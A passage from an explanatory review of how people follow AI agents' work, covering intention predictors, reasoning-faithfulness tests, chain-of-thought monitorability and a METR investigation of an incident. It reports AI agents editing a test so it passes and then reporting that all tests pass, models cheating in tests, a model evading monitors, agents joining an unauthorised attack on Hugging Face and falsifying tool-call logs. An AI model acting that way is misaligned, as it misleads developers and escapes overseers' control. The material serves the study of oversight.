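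Designers could also change the messages without changing the policy. The agent could announce a subtask only after the manager had chosen it several times in a row, though the message would then arrive later. It could also state conditions, as the decision tree in Minecraft did. A rule about what the robot will do if the person builds remains true when she stops building and the robot changes jobs. This may be one reason why players rated the robot with the tree so highly, although the experiments also differed in the game, the agent and the form of the explanation. But a rule takes longer to read than a subtask, and even the small Minecraft trees seemed too much for people who were busy building. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the agent's plan stayed the same while the student read the reasons for it.

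The second recommendation is to give the agent a model of its partner. The manager received the person's position but had no separate model of what she was trying to do, so it couldn't detect her mistakes or suggest a way to share the work. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) tested part of this idea with an agent that shared its beliefs about its teammate's goals. People thought better of the collaboration, but team performance did not improve. This shows that messages during play can improve how people feel about working with an agent, so the lower bond in the cooking experiment is not an inevitable result of communicating.

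### Predicting an opaque agent's next moves

Some agents have no subtasks or readable tree to show a teammate. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate program that observes such an agent and predicts its next three moves. The player sees the prediction as a trail of arrows and icons on the kitchen floor. The program needs no access to the agent's policy, so it can work with any agent whose past games are available.

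The researchers first recorded the agent playing with copies of itself and with other agents at three levels of skill. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on these games. It takes in the last ten steps of play and gives a probability for each of the six possible actions at each of the next three steps. Training adjusts the network to raise

log *P*(first move) + log *P*(second move) + log *P*(third move)

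where each *P* is the probability that the network gave to the move the agent actually made. Six actions can form 216 different sequences of three, so the researchers made the problem easier by predicting each move separately. The disadvantage is that the separate predictions may not fit together. If the agent is about equally likely to go up twice or left twice, the most probable first and second moves could combine into a path that it would never take.

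In the main experiment, 87 people played in five kitchens, each with two different agents. One agent had trained only with itself and was strong but inflexible. The other had trained with varied partners and was more cooperative. A third of the participants saw the predictions, a third saw random ones, and a third saw none. The random predictions tested whether simply having arrows on the screen improved people's play.

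The real predictions raised scores in four of the five kitchens, with both agents. Random predictions brought no such gain. The table shows how often the predicted moves were right when the agents played with people:

| Kitchen | Accuracy, agent trained with itself | Accuracy, agent trained with varied partners | Did predictions raise scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 82% | 87% | Yes |
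| Double Rings | 62% | 78% | Yes |
| Double Counters | 66% | 77% | Yes |
| Matrix | 60% | 77% | Yes |
| Clear Division | 78% | 83% | No |

A prediction's value evidently depends on more than its accuracy. In Clear Division, one cook could fill the pots while the other served, and their paths hardly crossed, so people had little need of predictions, even though the predictions there were among the most accurate. In Matrix, the cooks could sensibly share the work in several ways, and predictions helped even though they were less accurate. Similarly, the robot arm's exaggerated movement helped people only when the cups were close together.

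People who saw the real predictions also rated their ability to predict the agent's intentions higher than the other two groups did. They rated the teamwork as more efficient than people without predictions did, but this difference was not significant. The analysis of these ratings seems to treat each game as independent, even though each person rated several, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

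Wang and colleagues' results are more encouraging than those from the agent that announced its subtasks, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of message is better. Wang and colleagues had more than twice as many participants, tested five kitchens, and slowed the game to five steps per second, half Fernandes and Sardinha's speed. Their arrows appeared on the kitchen floor, where players were already looking, rather than in a bar at the bottom of the screen.

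The arrows also commit the agent to much less than the name of a subtask would. Three moves take 0.6 seconds at that speed, so a new prediction soon replaces the old one, and a wrong arrow doesn't look like a broken promise. Three moves' notice is enough to help a player avoid a collision in a narrow passage, but not to tell her whether to fetch a dish or another onion. The name of a subtask could tell her that if the agent kept to it.

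The predictor also gives no reasons. It bases its forecast on patterns in past games, so the forecast can be right without reflecting anything the agent used to choose its move. It was less accurate with people than with artificial partners in seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, probably because people play in more varied ways. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with such a predictor to mislead the player. They propose extending it to name the agent's current goal, which would be easier to understand than a row of arrows. But if the agent changes its goal as often as the cooking manager changes its subtask, the label would also go out of date before a teammate could act on it.

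## Language-model agents and their written accounts of their own work

The cooking agent could announce only the twelve subtasks its designers had named, but an agent built on a language model can describe its work in any words. A language model is a neural network trained to continue a text. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes either a message or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a program. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. Such an agent may work for hours on its own, so its human teammates learn what it did mostly by reading what it wrote.

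### A coding task and its paper trail

Suppose that an online shop sometimes subtracts a discount twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds the fault and corrects it, but one of the shop's 212 automatic tests then fails. The agent changes the total that this test expects, and the test passes. The developer could find out about this from five kinds of text:

| Text | What it contains in this case |
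|---|---|
| Plan | Reproduce the fault, find the cause, correct it, run the tests |
| Reasoning text | The gift-card test now fails. Its expected total may be out of date, so change it. |
| Log of tool calls | Edit to the checkout file, test run with one failure, edit to the gift-card test, test run with no failures |
| Progress message | "Resolving a failing test" |
| Final report | "Fixed the double discount. All 212 tests pass." |

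The final report is true, but it would lead the developer to think the shop still passes its original tests. If the old total was right, customers with gift cards will now pay the wrong amount.

She sees the plan before the agent has changed anything, so she can easily correct a misunderstanding. The plan can't mention the failing test, because nobody had foreseen it. It also constrains the agent less than a BDI agent's plan does, because for a language model the plan is only more text in its input, and the model may then do something else. She can still compare the plan with the log afterwards and notice an edit that the plan didn't mention.

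The log is usually the best evidence of what the agent did, because the surrounding software records it rather than the model. It shows that the agent edited the test, but not whether the agent was correcting a mistake in the test or just making it pass. The progress message arrives while she can still step in, but "resolving a failing test" could mean repairing the shop or rewriting the test. Only the reasoning text might explain why the agent made the edit, if it is faithful and she can see it.

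Many developers see only part of a model's written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models give users summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its own tools but doesn't pass it on to the programs that other companies build on its models. Summarizing adds another step at which the change to the test could be omitted.

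People can also misjudge an agent after reading its plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in the planning and the execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved in carrying it out, but people easily misplaced their trust when a plan only seemed plausible.

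### Testing reasoning text with a planted hint

Language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, mainly because, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes, doing so improves their performance. The model produces this text one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from everything written before. It can therefore use a written intermediate result in the next step, like a figure carried over in a sum on paper. But the text shows none of the many calculations the network does for each word, so a model can use a fact without writing it down.

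The most common test of faithfulness plants such a fact. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, describes one version:

1. The researchers collect open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. They ask each question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
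4. Another language model reads the reasoning in those cases and judges whether it admits that the hint influenced the answer.

The score is then

faithfulness = switches that the reasoning attributes to the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If the hint changes the model's answer to 80 of 200 questions, and the reasoning mentions this effect in 20 of those 80, the score is 25%. The other 120 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

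The hint in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) is simply a remark in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. Teammates often make such remarks. If the developer says she suspects the tax module, and the agent then blames it in a page of reasoning that never mentions her suspicion, she may think the agent has independently confirmed her guess. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) gives two more examples of natural hints: an accidentally leaked answer and a prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in the material that the model reads.

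Researchers have used the test since 2023. In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mentioned such hints significantly more often than other models did. But later that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are a historical baseline.

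Newer work suggests that no single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where and how the model receives the cue. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites results from the MonitorBench benchmark, in which the reasoning revealed less when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. An agent's reasoning during a long coding task may therefore reveal more than its reasoning about a quiz question.

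Training also affects whether a model discloses what it relied on. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems with hints, 75% of which were right, so copying them usually gave the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often as training went on, but seldom mentioned them. A reward for right answers does not encourage a model to report where they came from. Four modified training methods all made the model mention the hints much more often.

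The hint test shows only whether the written reasoning leaves something out. Other researchers test whether the model uses the reasoning it does write down. They cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its answer some other way.

### Whether a reader can use the text

A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's reasoning to catch problems. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers should test separately whether reasoning text reflects the model's computation and whether a monitor can detect the behaviour in question. They examined three models in two case studies, which had opposite results.

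In one study, models reasoned about security flaws in software. Probing and altering the networks' internal activity gave evidence that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their behavior. But a monitor reading their reasoning text did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even when it had the correct answers for comparison. In another study, models answered factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor could tell when the hint had changed an answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A developer can therefore learn something from reasoning text that nobody has traced to the model's workings, but she can also miss information that researchers are able to find inside the model.

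How much a monitor learns from a model's reasoning also depends on the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which readers used a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer was correct. How much the reasoning helped varied substantially with the reader's capability and whether the reader could see the original question.

Reasoning text can still expose misconduct. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, used simple monitoring to find models cheating in its own tests. METR's June–August 2025 progress report (2025) says the models knew users would not want this and did it anyway. A log might show the cheating but would be less likely to show that the models knew it was unwanted.

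### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning text and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in a longer technical document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

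OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of reasoning concealed in text about something else. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that, in the company's view, Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This fits the comparison with a sum on paper, since a model that has to write down its intermediate results can't easily hide them.

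That protection could disappear. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work, one of which is that the model needs written reasoning for complex problems. A model that passed along its intermediate results as lists of numbers instead of words would fail this condition. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* describes research on such models. *Transparency Disclosures* proposes that developers publish an indicator for each condition so that outsiders can see where monitoring began to fail.

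OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much of that the monitors catch. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 tasks out of 1,000 and the monitors catch 8. If a newer model also misbehaves in 10 tasks but the monitors catch 4, the number of flags halves even though both models misbehave equally often. Other OpenAI tests also point to better behaviour, and monitors that check actions as well as reasoning depend less on what the model writes. Even so, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model has also become harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

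### What builders mean by transparency

Some developers now divide a job among several language-model agents, so people may also have to read the messages the agents send each other. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built at least a working prototype of such a system and used it in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer.

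Participants wanted transparency for different people and purposes. Several wanted developers to see the system's inner workings so they could find faults. One wanted to know what each agent knew at every moment, because a decision could go wrong there. Some thought it more important to tell users what a system can't do, which product descriptions rarely mention. Those who worked under strict rules wanted to trace where an answer came from and which data an agent had used. One participant wanted to show the agents' exchanges as a group chat or a flow diagram, depending on the task. Another objected that the interface doesn't have to be a chat just because the agents talk to each other.

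The needs of developers, users and auditors can conflict. A record of every message helps a developer find a bug but may overwhelm a user, and a summary written for the user may leave out what an auditor needs.

The catch-22 in the title came from a participant who considered transparency essential for trust. An organisation needs transparency before it can rely on a system in the long term. But potential customers mainly want proof at first that the system works, and they don't ask for transparency until they have begun to depend on it. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something has gone wrong. By then it may be too late, because if the system wasn't recording its agents' messages, developers can't produce a record after the failure.

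The interviews show what builders think, and builders may be mistaken about what users need. One participant's team had the model attach a confidence rating to each reply, and considered letting users hide replies rated below a chosen level. This would help users only if the ratings matched how often the model was right, and the study did not test this. All 13 participants worked for the same company, so builders elsewhere may have other priorities.

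### What investigators learned from 70,000 messages

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

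The investigators worked out which agents had organised what by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of those on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to that agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information.

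The agents' reasoning text helped explain why they cooperated. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had found an improper way to get the answers. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, though as far as METR knows, OpenAI was not running any such check. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked, whereas someone who saw only the attack might have assumed that they were after the answers. Unlike the observer of Dennett's mouse, the investigators had the agents' own words to help them separate belief from desire.

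METR also found that agents had falsified entries in the log of tool calls, normally the most reliable record, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it might have missed more skilful ones. The agents showed no similar interest in altering their reasoning text, apparently because they didn't expect the scoring program to read it. METR isn't sure why they thought so, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. The text may have been candid because the agents saw no advantage in changing it, so agents that expected someone to read it might write differently.

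The investigators had the agents' messages but found them hard to understand. Many were long strings of capitals and abbreviations and used the agents' own vocabulary. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The investigators also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of words or parts of words, so they gave most of the reading to other agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these analysts overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had given a malicious software change a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.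 About 5% of the agents involved in the incident also ran on Sol. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

Even simple counts depended on how the analysts defined their categories. They counted at least 20% of agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition, and about 50% under a looser one.

The investigators could not answer some questions from the records. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so they could read what it had written but could not change its situation to test how it behaved. Druce and colleagues had run that kind of test when they removed the enemies from Amidar. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents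 would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Commenters on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised these limits. One refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and decide whether to invite METR back. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Another commenter worried that coordinated misconduct might not be obvious in any single transcript, and that an employee responsible for hundreds of agents would see only summaries of summaries, possibly written by a model that sympathised with the agents.

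### Do older ideas about teams still apply?

The message board had assignments, coordinators and rules for sharing equipment, much like a human organisation. Researchers disagree about how far the theory of teamwork developed for people and more predictable machines applies to people working with such agents.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, think that much of the earlier research on agents still applies to language-model agents. For example, a personal assistant that organises someone's week may move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before it cancels an important meeting. It would be useless if it asked about everything, but it would eventually overstep if it never asked. Researchers on adjustable autonomy had already worked out rules for when an agent should act, ask or hand back control. Mirsky and colleagues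 would use a language model for the conversation and store the agent's beliefs, goals and commitments in a separate structure that people can inspect, as in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. They blame recent security incidents partly on language-model researchers' failure to draw on this earlier work.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, accept part of this. They agree that situation awareness still describes what a person and an agent need to share. But the theory of how teams share it assumes that teammates understand each other better the more they interact, and Lou and colleagues doubt that this holds for language-model agents. Such an agent can change course mid-task, and its fluent explanations may have little evidence behind them. Its model, instructions, tools and memory can also change between sessions, so a developer's experience of her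 agent can go out of date, as it can for Wood's handlers.

Both papers argue that people should be able to inspect what an agent has understood and what it intends to do. They disagree about whether this would keep the team coordinated. The answer depends on whether the record people inspect also controls what the agent does. Suppose an agent commits to getting a developer's approval before each edit to a test. If the software blocks unapproved edits, the commitment holds whatever the model writes. If the commitment is only text for the model to read, the agent can depart from it as easily as from a plan. Mirsky and colleagues themselves warn that formal guarantees can fail when a model misinterprets language or a tool has unexpected effects. Neither paper reports a new experiment, so the question remains open.

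Findings may not transfer well even between teams with older kinds of AI. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers by features such as how members depend on each other, who leads and how long the team lasts. They found five types, from an AI assistant to a group of equals. A developer who gives a coding agent a task and reads its report hours later takes turns with the agent, while the cooks in the game Overcooked work at the same time. An experiment on how often the cooking agent should speak may therefore be little help in deciding how often the coding agent should report.
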